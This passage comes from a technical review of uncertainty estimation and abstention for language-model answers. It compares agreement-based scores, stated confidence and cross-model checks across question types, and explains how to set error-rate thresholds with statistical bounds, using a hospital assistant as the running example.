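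The ranking also depends on the grader. For this table, Vashurin and colleagues used AlignScore, which may share some errors with the NLI model inside Deg. They also graded the translations with COMET, a model trained to judge translation quality. Averaged over two language pairs and two models, Deg scored 0.26 and ROUGE-L 0.10 under AlignScore, but under COMET Deg scored 0.32 and ROUGE-L 0.38. The advantage of comparing meaning in long outputs may therefore be partly due to the choice of grader.

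The two models were also base models, which tend to copy the format of the examples in the prompt. A chat model may give a one-word answer as a full sentence, which would put the same question in a different row of the table.

### Calculations and chains of facts

In arithmetic, two different final numbers can't both be right, so if samples disagree, at least one is wrong. If the errors are random slips, they scatter over many numbers while the correct calculations agree. This is the best case for agreement scores, and it fits Xiong and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where agreement did far better than stated confidence. But a model that misreads the problem, for example by overlooking the word "each", may reach the same wrong total every time.

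Disagreement in the working is a much weaker sign of error than disagreement in the final answer, because there is often more than one way to solve a problem. Scores that compare whole solutions mix the two kinds of disagreement. This may explain why ROUGE-L beat Deg on GSM8K with the two base models, even though the reference solutions average 129 tokens and, based on the table by length, Deg should do better at that length. A slip early in a calculation changes many of the numbers after it, which lowers the overlap in wording. An NLI model has to judge the whole calculation as if it were a statement, and it may miss a changed number or treat two valid methods as different claims. Counting clusters of meaning did especially badly, with an average PRR of 0.21 compared with 0.45 for ROUGE-L.

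Software can avoid the problem by extracting the final number. Arana and colleagues did this on 50 GSM8K questions, but the AUROC over four models was only 0.680. Strong models make few errors on such questions, which makes the low score less discouraging. GPT-4o got 96% right, so there were only two wrong answers to detect.

Multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one source, also involve several steps, but each step is recalling a fact. To say in which country a film's director was born, a model must identify the director and then recall the birthplace. Samples may disagree because the model is unsure of either fact. They may also agree by chance if two candidate directors were born in the same country, since a final answer of "France" doesn't show which director the model identified.

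On HotpotQA, the multi-hop set in Wang and Zhang's test, most methods ranked answers about as well as on TriviaQA, and the order of the leading methods changed only slightly. Calibration changed more. Qwen3-4B answered 26% of the questions correctly, but when it reasoned and gave a single number, its calibration error was 64 percentage points, which implies an average stated confidence of about 90%. VPD cut the error to 20 points and raised the AUROC from 73.2% to 79.7%. Its "None of the above" option is useful when the model often can't produce the right answer. VPD's ranking advantage disappeared with GPT-5-mini, which answered 62% of the questions correctly.

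### Questions about a supplied text

When the prompt contains the answer, the model's answers can disagree even if it doesn't lack a fact. It may have misread a sentence, connected "she" with the wrong person, or quoted a longer or shorter part of the text. Quoting more or less of the text isn't an error. "In the barn" and "the barn behind the house" may both be acceptable, but a strict comparison would count them as disagreement.

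The performance of stated confidence drops more than that of agreement in this setting. In LM-Polygraph, the PRR of a single number stated with the answer was about three quarters of EigV's on TriviaQA but only about 40% of EigV's on CoQA. In Wang and Zhang's results, too, the single-number prompt's average AUROC was almost ten points lower on CoQA than on HotpotQA, while Deg's was only about four points lower. Having the passage may make a model more confident that its answer is right. Wang and Zhang suggest that long conversations add uncertainty that methods using only the question and answers don't fully capture.

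Asking for a full distribution helped some models a lot. For Qwen3-30B on CoQA, the AUROC was 59.9% with a single number, 74.1% with Deg and 78.5% with one VPD reply. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Deg did better than VPD, at 81.4% compared with 67.9%. These models answer around 90% of the CoQA questions correctly, so each figure depends on about 50 errors.

Checking whether samples agree can miss errors that come from the prompt. If a hospital's software adds an outdated leaflet to the prompt, the model may copy the same wrong dose from it in every sample. CoQA can't test this, because its passages contain the right answers.

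### Questions with several right answers

Some questions produce different answers even from a model that knows everything relevant. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate doubt about what a question means from doubt about the answer. If $d$ is a possible interpretation of the question $q$, the probability of an answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\, P(d \mid q).$$

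One of their examples is "Where does the new fallout game take place?" A model that can correctly name the setting of every game in the Fallout series may still give different answers, because it isn't clear which game is meant.

"Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions" tested Google's PaLM with ten samples per question and used repetition, the share of samples that match the temperature-0 answer, as a confidence score. On clear questions, the probability of the answer's tokens had a slightly higher AUROC than repetition, 0.843 compared with 0.830. On ambiguous questions, repetition had the higher AUROC, 0.821 compared with 0.731 for token probability, and counting distinct answers fell in between at 0.767. For ambiguous questions, the prompt showed PaLM how to state an interpretation before answering, and an answer counted as right if it fitted any interpretation that human annotators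 had listed.

Cole and colleagues conclude that repetition is also more reliable than having the model check its own answer. But they tested the self-check only on clear questions, so their experiment doesn't show whether agreement or stated confidence works better on ambiguous ones.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes that comparison with 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third lacks a detail without which nobody could answer it, and the only correct response is to ask for clarification. These are the average PRRs of the main black-box scores over five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B:

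| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated in a second turn | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Ecc | 0.553 | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |

Stated confidence ranks first when a question has one right answer and last when it has several. All the scores get worse in the second column because samples can now disagree and both be correct, as when one says "Royalists" and the next says "Parliamentarians". It is less clear why the score for stated confidence falls the most, but perhaps the model states lower confidence when other answers are also acceptable. The score for VPD, which the experiment did not include, could fall even further because its probabilities must add up to 1, so two equally good answers can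 get at most 50% each.

The first column is surprising, since agreement usually beats a single stated number on open questions. The choice of models or questions may explain this. Human annotators checked that each question had a single answer, whereas ordinary test sets contain more ambiguous questions. Cole and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of the questions in NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, are underspecified. Some of agreement's lead in the broad comparisons could therefore come from questions with more than one defensible answer.

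Missing details cause the opposite problem. *Why Don't You Know?* found that they make uncertainty scores too low, because models tend to settle on one reading and answer confidently. If a nurse asks "How often can he take it?", the model may assume a common painkiller in every sample. Agreement then shows only that the model makes the same assumption each time. Cole and colleagues would count such an answer as right if it fitted one of the listed interpretations, while *Why Don't You Know?* counts it as wrong. This difference in grading is one reason agreement looks robust to ambiguity in Cole and colleagues' experiment but not in the other.

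A system that could tell an unclear question from a gap in knowledge could ask the nurse which medicine she means instead of forwarding the question to the pharmacist. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty scores, but its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity. The scores alone are a poor substitute for these labels. When Cole and colleagues used scores to predict which questions were ambiguous, the best one was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous".

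The text of the sampled answers may be more informative than a score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second model to classify whether the samples differ because the question is unclear, because the first model lacks knowledge, or both. Clarifying the questions that the second model labeled ambiguous greatly reduced the disagreement, which suggests that the labels were often right. Other methods generate several clarified versions of each question and compare the answers, but *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes the extra model calls as too slow for real-time use.

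## Why the ranking changes with the model

Even when the questions stay the same, the better method can depend on the model that answers them. The clearest case is in Wang and Zhang's results on TriviaQA. With Qwen3-30B, Deg had an AUROC of 83.7%, far above the 70.1% of a single VPD reply, in which the model spreads its confidence over several answers. With GPT-5-mini, VPD led by 83.3% to 74.0%. The table gives the AUROC of Deg, then that of VPD, for every model and open-ended question set:

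| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | **83.7** vs. 74.7 | 78.0 vs. **79.7** | **77.8** vs. 75.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | **83.7** vs. 70.1 | **81.2** vs. 76.3 | 74.1 vs. **78.5** |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.9 vs. **80.2** | **82.7** vs. 78.0 | **81.4** vs. 67.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0 vs. **83.3** | 78.0 vs. **81.6** | 71.7 vs. **80.3** |

On TriviaQA, Deg does better with the two Qwen3 models and VPD does better with the two stronger models. But on CoQA, Deg leads by more than 13 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5-mini is the only model for which the same method does best on all three datasets.

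Some of these gaps could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini each got just under 60 of the 500 TriviaQA questions wrong, so VPD's lead with either model is only about two standard errors. Its lead with GPT-5-mini on CoQA is based on fewer than 30 errors. Chance is a much harder explanation to defend for the overall swing on TriviaQA, where Deg goes from 14 points ahead with Qwen3-30B to 9 points behind with GPT-5-mini.

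### What model size explains

From Qwen3-30B to GPT-5-mini, Deg fell by about 10 points and VPD rose by about 13. A full explanation of the new ranking has to cover both why agreement worked less well with the stronger model and why stated confidence worked better.

Model size alone does not explain the change in ranking. The best test of size in Wang and Zhang's data is the comparison between Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-4B, which come from the same family. Qwen3-30B got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right and Qwen3-4B got 48%, but Deg scored 83.7% with both. When the models reasoned and stated their confidence as a single number, the larger model had a lower AUROC on all three question sets (69.2% against 73.7% on TriviaQA). The two models may be closer in size than their names suggest, since Qwen3-30B uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token.

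DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than either model, but its stated confidence was still poor on CoQA. All four single-reply prompts had an AUROC below 70%, so the problem isn't specific to VPD. Asking for VPD five times raised its AUROC to 82.2%, about the same as Deg's.

### Varied phrasing

Wang and Zhang suggest, but did not test, that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways than the other models, which would weaken any score based on similarity. If they are right, GPT-5-mini's correct answers look inconsistent even though they mean the same thing, perhaps because the NLI model fails to recognize some paraphrases.

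*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different cause, based on a small test of newer models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 100 TriviaQA questions. Each model gave a short answer with a confidence, then answered the question three more times. The agreement score was the share of those three answers that matched the original, using TriviaQA's lists of accepted names instead of an NLI model to find matches. The researchers also checked by hand every answer that the automatic grading had marked wrong, and dropped one disputed question.

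Agreement had an AUROC of only 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Sonnet 5, close to Deg's results with Wang and Zhang's stronger models. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Against those four, a right answer can at best tie, which counts as half. Even if agreement had ranked the other five errors perfectly, its AUROC would have been

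$$\tfrac{5}{9}\times 1 + \tfrac{4}{9}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.78.$$

The actual score was about one point lower, so varied phrasing can have reduced it only slightly. For Sonnet 5, two of the eight errors were unanimous, and the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.875. Phrasing could therefore have had a larger effect, although uncertainty about some correct answers may also have lowered Sonnet 5's score.

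### The share of consistent errors

As models improve, mistakes that they repeat in every sample may make up a larger share of their errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error consistent only if an NLI model judged all 15 equivalent to the original answer. On TriviaQA and SciQ, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

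If the number of consistent errors stays the same while the others disappear, agreement scores get worse. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so the two kinds of error contribute in proportion to their numbers:

$$\text{AUROC} = c\,A_{\text{consistent}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{inconsistent}},$$

where $c$ is the share of errors that are consistent and each $A$ is the AUROC on one kind of error. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues measured 0.44 and 0.91 for semantic entropy. The low value is partly a matter of definition, since they selected the consistent errors for their lack of variation.

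Suppose Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini each make 27 consistent errors on Wang and Zhang's 500 TriviaQA questions. That is 20% of Qwen3-30B's roughly 135 errors and 47% of GPT-5-mini's 58. The formula then gives AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.69, close to the 0.82 and 0.71 that Wang and Zhang measured for semantic entropy. The 27 is an assumption that happens to fit, so the match isn't proof, but it shows that a constant number of consistent errors could account for the whole fall in agreement's performance.

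The same assumption fails for the weakest model, Qwen3-4B. The model made about 259 errors, so semantic entropy should have scored 0.86, but it scored 0.81. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes more errors look consistent than Wang and Zhang's temperature of 1 would.

Rewording the question can expose mistakes that a model repeats only when the wording stays the same. On TriviaQA, SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy, which both reword the question, beat Deg by roughly 3 to 6 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They led by less than a point with Qwen3-30B and didn't lead at all with Qwen3-4B. This pattern fits the idea that stronger models more often repeat the same mistake, but it is only suggestive because there were fewer than 60 errors per model.

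### Reasoning and further training

Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Each model uses the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training or size can't affect the comparison. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

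Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If six samples are wrong and split four to two, $C$ is 14/30, or 0.47. If all six give the same wrong answer, it is 1. These are the averages for three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice sets:

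| Question set | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rises with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Many of the differences are imprecise, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction. The index might rise simply because reasoning removes many errors and the questions that remain are ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. To check, Althoubi kept only the questions on which each mode gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left.

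This could help explain the crossover on TriviaQA, because GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and the two Qwen3 versions in Wang and Zhang's test are not. But Wang and Zhang asked every model to reason step by step, which makes the contrast smaller, and Althoubi used no open factual questions. Errors can also become more consistent without becoming more common. With reasoning, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

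The evidence on further training is less direct. Althoubi cites research in which reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers narrowed the range of reasoning a model explored. That experiment included only correct solutions, so it does not show whether such training also makes wrong answers match more often.

### Whether stated confidence adds information

Stated confidence did very well in Meyer and colleagues' test. When the models gave their confidence together with the answer, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5. Asking for it in a second turn lowered DeepSeek Flash's AUROC to 0.920 and raised Sonnet 5's to 0.959, so the better prompt may also differ between models. But each model made only eight or nine errors, so moving a single error in the ranking can change the AUROC by 0.11 or more.

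The scores are high enough to show that stated confidence caught some errors that agreement missed. DeepSeek Flash's AUROC of 0.956 is an average over nine errors. Even if its confidence ranked the five non-unanimous errors below every right answer, it must have ranked the four unanimous ones below at least about 90% of the right answers on average. For Sonnet 5's two unanimous errors, the minimum is about 75%.

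Tan and colleagues found a weaker effect in older models. They asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the token for "true", which isn't available to a black-box method. On consistent errors, this self-check had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.75 on TriviaQA but only between 0.53 and 0.66 on SciQ. Semantic entropy was near or below 0.5 on both datasets.

Stated confidence can also beat agreement without giving any extra information about whether the answer is true. Suppose a model gives one answer 85% of the time. Three extra samples will all repeat that answer in 61% of cases, giving an agreement score of 1. If the model states 85% confidence, it has described its own spread of answers more precisely than three samples could. Stated confidence would then measure the same thing as sampling, with less computation.

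Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked at this distinction directly. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. For each question they calculated two quantities from the probabilities the model gave the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

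$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is their entropy and $M$ the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options 90% and divides the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.69 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.90 if the favored option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy ($r = 0.04$). Training raised the correlation to 0.73, but the confidence then came from a small classifier that read the model's internal states instead of from the model's written output. What the classifier learned depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical topics absent from the training questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model consistently picked a wrong option.

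On arithmetic, confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, confidence again followed consistency. Across all test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

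If stated confidence works the same way, it adds information to sampling mainly on familiar kinds of questions, where the model has in effect learned how often it fails. On unfamiliar kinds, it would repeat what sampling already shows. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that a model whose confidence is higher for right answers than wrong ones on trivia would also give low confidence to errors about drug interactions that it repeats across samples. This might also explain why stated confidence did so well in Meyer and colleagues' test, since TriviaQA is an old public dataset and developers may have trained their models on similar questions.

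Yax and colleagues tested models with at most about nine billion parameters, which answered without reasoning and judged each question before answering it. Their findings may not extend to a large commercial model that reasons through a question and then rates its answer, because that rating may draw on other evidence.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

To test whether varied phrasing or consistent errors better explain GPT-5-mini's result on TriviaQA, someone could group its answers in Wang and Zhang's released data by hand and recalculate Deg. Hand grouping would correct for varied phrasing, which makes right answers look less consistent, but not for consistent errors, which make wrong answers look more consistent. If Deg's AUROC rose to about 84%, as with Qwen3-30B, the NLI model would be the cause. If it stayed near 74% and many of the errors were unanimous, consistent errors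 would be the better explanation.

To test self-assessment, researchers could draw perhaps 50 samples per question and keep only the questions on which all 50 agree. If the AUROC of stated confidence on those questions were close to 50%, stated confidence would add nothing to thorough sampling. A value well above 50% would show that stated confidence carries information about errors that sampling misses. The researchers would need at least a few dozen unanimous errors, which takes thousands of questions for a strong model.

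Measuring the effect of further training requires successive versions of one model. If a later version gave as many right answers as an earlier one at the same temperature, but its errors were more consistent, training would have narrowed the range of its answers. Customers of a closed model usually can't run this test because they don't have access to the earlier versions.

### Checking against a second model

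If consistent errors are the main problem, better ways of comparing a model's own samples won't help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the room for improvement by training a neural network to predict wrong answers from the matrix of entailment scores, using ten samples per question. They used the network's AUROC to estimate the limit for any score computed from that matrix. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, with two Llama models and Mixtral, the best existing score nearly reached that limit. The true limit could be higher, since a better network might find patterns that this one missed. But Deg was among the stronger scores, so a complicated formula would probably add little.

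A second model adds new information because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

Xue and colleagues extended Deg to two models. The software draws answers from both, and the cross-model score $U_{\text{cross}}$ is one minus the average similarity between the first model's answers and the second's. The combined score is

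$$U = (1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{Deg}} + \lambda\,U_{\text{cross}},$$

where the user sets the weight $\lambda$ with graded answers. If the first model dates the treaty to 1848 in every sample and the second says 1856 every time, $U_{\text{Deg}}$ is 0 but $U_{\text{cross}}$ is 1, so the combined score rises to $\lambda$.

With Llama-3-70B as the second model, cross-checking raised AUROC by 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and by 0.07 on Natural Questions, averaged over the models tested. Cross-checking can also cause false alarms. If the second model generates a different made-up year each time, its answers won't match the first model's answer of 1848, even when 1848 is correct.

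*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on five models of seven to nine billion parameters, with ten samples in each case. Deg used ten samples from one model, while the cross-model method compared two from each of the five. Comparing across models raised the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. In a separate test on SimpleQA, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Deg was barely better than chance at 0.53, and the other models' answers raised AUROC only to 0.58.

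The gains in selective accuracy are smaller. These are the averages over the five models when the system answers 80% of the questions:

| Question set | Deg, one model | Comparison across models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GSM8K | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 73.0% |

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was most informative when the models tended to get the same questions right, because a disagreement then usually meant an error. It was less useful on questions with several valid answers. Shared misconceptions could also be a problem on TruthfulQA, because models that learned the same myth from similar training data will agree on the wrong answer.

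The two papers disagree about which answers to check with a second model. To save computation, Xue and colleagues use the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately with each other, and they accept answers with high agreement unchecked. Hamidieh and colleagues found that checking against a second model separated right from wrong answers best where the first model's answers agreed most. They object that Xue and colleagues' rule accepts errors that the first model makes consistently.

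Xue and colleagues' results partly support the objection. To keep 95% of the improvement, they had to check between 72% and 87% of the questions, so the useful checks extended beyond a narrow middle range. They also tested older models, whose errors were probably inconsistent more often than those of current models. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors were unanimous, so skipping every unanimous answer from a model like it would leave almost half the errors unchecked.

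## Choosing a method and setting the threshold

The ranking of methods depends on both the questions and the model, so published comparisons can supply a shortlist but not a final choice. Anyone building a system that abstains has to test the shortlisted methods on their own questions. For the hospital's assistant, the work could go like this:

1. The hospital takes a random sample of about 600 questions that nurses have really asked, and splits them at random into a comparison set and a checking set of 300 each.
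2. It shortlists two or three methods that suit the type of answer and the number of model calls it can afford.
3. Pharmacists grade the answers, and the hospital compares the methods on the comparison set at the coverage it needs.
4. It chooses a threshold on the comparison set and measures the error rate at that threshold on the checking set.
5. It repeats the test when the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.

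The sample has to be random because questions invented for the test, or saved because the model got them wrong, would give a misleading error rate. SteerConf and repeated VPD add grading work because they select their own answers, so a shortlist of three methods can mean grading three answers per question.

At 70% coverage, each method answers 210 questions from the comparison set. If about 90% of those answers are right, the standard error of the selective accuracy is about two points. Two methods that differ by one point are therefore effectively tied, and the hospital can choose the cheaper one.

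### What each method costs

The table lists the number of model calls and NLI comparisons per question for free-text answers. An NLI judgment depends on the order of the two answers, so comparing every pair among five samples in both directions takes 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons. The last column repeats the average AUROCs that Wang and Zhang measured on open-ended questions.

| Method | Model calls | NLI comparisons | AUROC |
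|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, asked once | 1 | 0 | 77.1 |
| VPD, asked five times | 5 | 8–20 | 82.5 |
| Five samples, lexical similarity | 6 | 0 | – |
| Five samples, Deg with NLI | 6 | 20 | 78.2 |
| SteerConf | 5 | 8–20 | 82.6 |

The six-call methods generate the displayed answer separately from the samples, so showing one of the samples instead saves a call. Repeated VPD and SteerConf need NLI only to check which answers match. Comparing each new answer with the existing groups takes eight NLI judgments if all five answers agree and 20 if they all differ. Multiple-choice letters and single numbers can be compared without NLI.

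Model calls are usually the largest expense, since the NLI model is small enough for the hospital to run itself. That changes with many samples, because the number of NLI comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Ten samples need 90 comparisons, and 20 need 380. SelfCheckGPT, which did about as well as Deg, compares the samples only with the displayed answer, so five samples need five judgments for a one-sentence answer.

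Five calls don't have to take five times as long as one, because the software can send them at the same time, but a self-check in a second turn can't start until the model has answered.

Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, a system that answers 70 of 100 questions gives about 13 wrong answers if it asks for VPD once (AUROC 77.1%) and about 11 if it asks five times (82.5%). Asking five times takes 400 extra calls per 100 questions, or roughly 200 for each error prevented. That would probably be worthwhile for a hospital but might not be for the maker of a trivia game.

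The shortlist can also include asking the model how much effort the task took, which takes little extra compute. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their finished answers from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities. The best single rating, usually effort or ability, averaged about 7 to 10 AUROC points higher than confidence. This gain is somewhat inflated because they picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. Effort worked better on reasoning tasks than on factual recall, where confidence and ability were more often the best predictors.

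### How many samples to draw

In Wang and Zhang's test on Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of agreement scores generally rose with the number of samples, while that of repeated verbalization fluctuated. An invented example shows why the rise slows down. Suppose the agreement score is the number of samples that match the displayed answer. Each sample matches a right answer 90% of the time. For 70% of the wrong answers, each sample matches 60% of the time. The other 30% are consistent errors, which each sample matches 90% of the time, just as it does right answers.

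| Samples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 84% |
| No limit | 85% |

Going from five samples to ten adds about five points, and going from ten to 20 adds three more but takes twice as many extra calls. No number of samples gets past 85%, because the method can't distinguish consistent errors from right answers. With a strong model that makes mostly consistent errors, the maximum is lower and the curve flattens sooner. The hospital can find its own curve by drawing 20 samples once for each question in the comparison set, then computing the score from the first three, five and ten.

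### From an observed error rate to a bound

Suppose the hospital has chosen a method and a threshold on the comparison set. Of the 300 questions in the checking set, 200 pass the threshold, and 10 of those answers are wrong. Coverage is 67% and the observed error rate is 5%. The true rate could be higher, because another 300 questions might have produced 15 errors.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard result from 1934, gives a limit for the true rate. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, use it to set abstention thresholds for language models. For $w$ wrong answers among $m$ that pass, the upper bound with confidence $1-\delta$ is

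$$R_{\text{upper}} = \text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\; w+1,\; m-w),$$

where BetaInv is the quantile function of the beta distribution, available in most statistics software. With $w = 10$, $m = 200$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 8.3%. If the true error rate were 8.3%, a sample of 200 would contain ten or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The hospital can therefore tell its nurses, with 95% confidence, that at most about one displayed answer in 12 is wrong.

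| Answers that pass | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 5.9% |

If the hospital wants a guarantee that the error rate is at most 5%, it can allow only four errors among 200 answers. With fewer than 59 passing answers, it can't get that guarantee even if every answer is right.

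Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the observed rate. Here that comes to 13.7%, so the simplicity is expensive.

### Why the threshold needs separate data

The bound of 8.3% holds for a threshold that the hospital fixed before it looked at the checking set. If the hospital had tried ten thresholds on those 300 questions and kept the loosest one with an acceptable bound, the guarantee would no longer hold. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one was too low would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The thresholds share most of their answers, so the actual chance is smaller, but still above 5%. Choosing the loosest threshold that passes also favors thresholds for which the sample happened to contain few errors.

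*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for two simple corrections. The hospital can choose the threshold on one set of questions and compute the bound on another, as in the procedure above. The bound then stays at 8.3%. If it has only one set, it can fix a list of $K$ candidate thresholds in advance and compute each bound with $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$. With ten candidates, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, and the bound for ten errors in 200 rises to 10.4%.

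Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the list of candidates. Their software picks the loosest threshold whose bound is below the target and reports the target as unattainable if no threshold qualifies. Their theorem requires the list to be fixed in advance and each bound to use $\delta/K$. But their printed algorithm tries every score in the graded data and uses the full $\delta$ each time, so code copied from it would lack the guarantee.

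A less cautious approach controls the error rate only approximately. An error rate of at most $\alpha$ among the accepted answers is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(E-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}\{U \le t\}\big] \le 0,$$

where $E$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $U$ is the uncertainty score and $t$ the threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) picks the largest threshold that meets a constraint of this kind on the graded questions, after a correction for sampling error. This is meant to withhold fewer answers, but the guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of graded questions grows. With 300 questions, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the safer choice.

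### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction also uses graded questions to turn a score into a guarantee, but the usual version guarantees that a set of answers contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (Yang and Liu, 2025) applies it to multiple-choice questions, using only how often each option occurs among the samples. The standard method finds how often the right option occurred among the samples for each graded question and sets a cutoff that about 90% of those frequencies reach. For a new question, it returns every option whose frequency reaches the cutoff. Yang and Liu tested six models on four question datasets and found that the share of answer sets missing the right option stayed within the chosen limits.

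A hospital could have the system answer only when the set contains a single option, but the 90% guarantee would not apply to those answers alone, because it is an average over all questions, including those the system declines. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions get a set with one option and that ten of the 100 sets miss the right answer. All ten misses could be among those 50, in which case 20% of the displayed answers would be wrong.

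Conformal alignment, a related method, controls the share of errors among the answers it selects. Wang, Duan and colleagues object that it must compare every new answer with the whole graded set and rejects many correct answers. For a system that gives one answer or none, a fixed threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound is easier to run and explain.

### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that the graded questions and future ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Wang, Duan and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the questions are independent draws from one source. A hospital may break either assumption if it collects its questions in January and uses the threshold in July, or if it adds a children's ward after setting the threshold.

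The system also has to stay the same. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge*, which checks mathematical answers with a proof program, the guarantee covers the whole pipeline, from generating the answers to selecting them, with every part kept fixed. For the hospital, that would include the language model, the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples and the NLI model.

The bound also depends on how accurately the pharmacists graded the answers. If they overlooked two wrong answers among the 200, the true count was 12, and the bound should have been higher than 8.3%.

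### Deriving the threshold from costs

A target such as "at most 5% wrong" is often arbitrary. If the hospital can put rough values on the outcomes, it can work out when answering is worthwhile. Let a right answer be worth $b$, a wrong one cost $c$ and an abstention cost $a$, for example in the pharmacist's time. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected value when

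$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c > -a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c-a}{b+c}.$$

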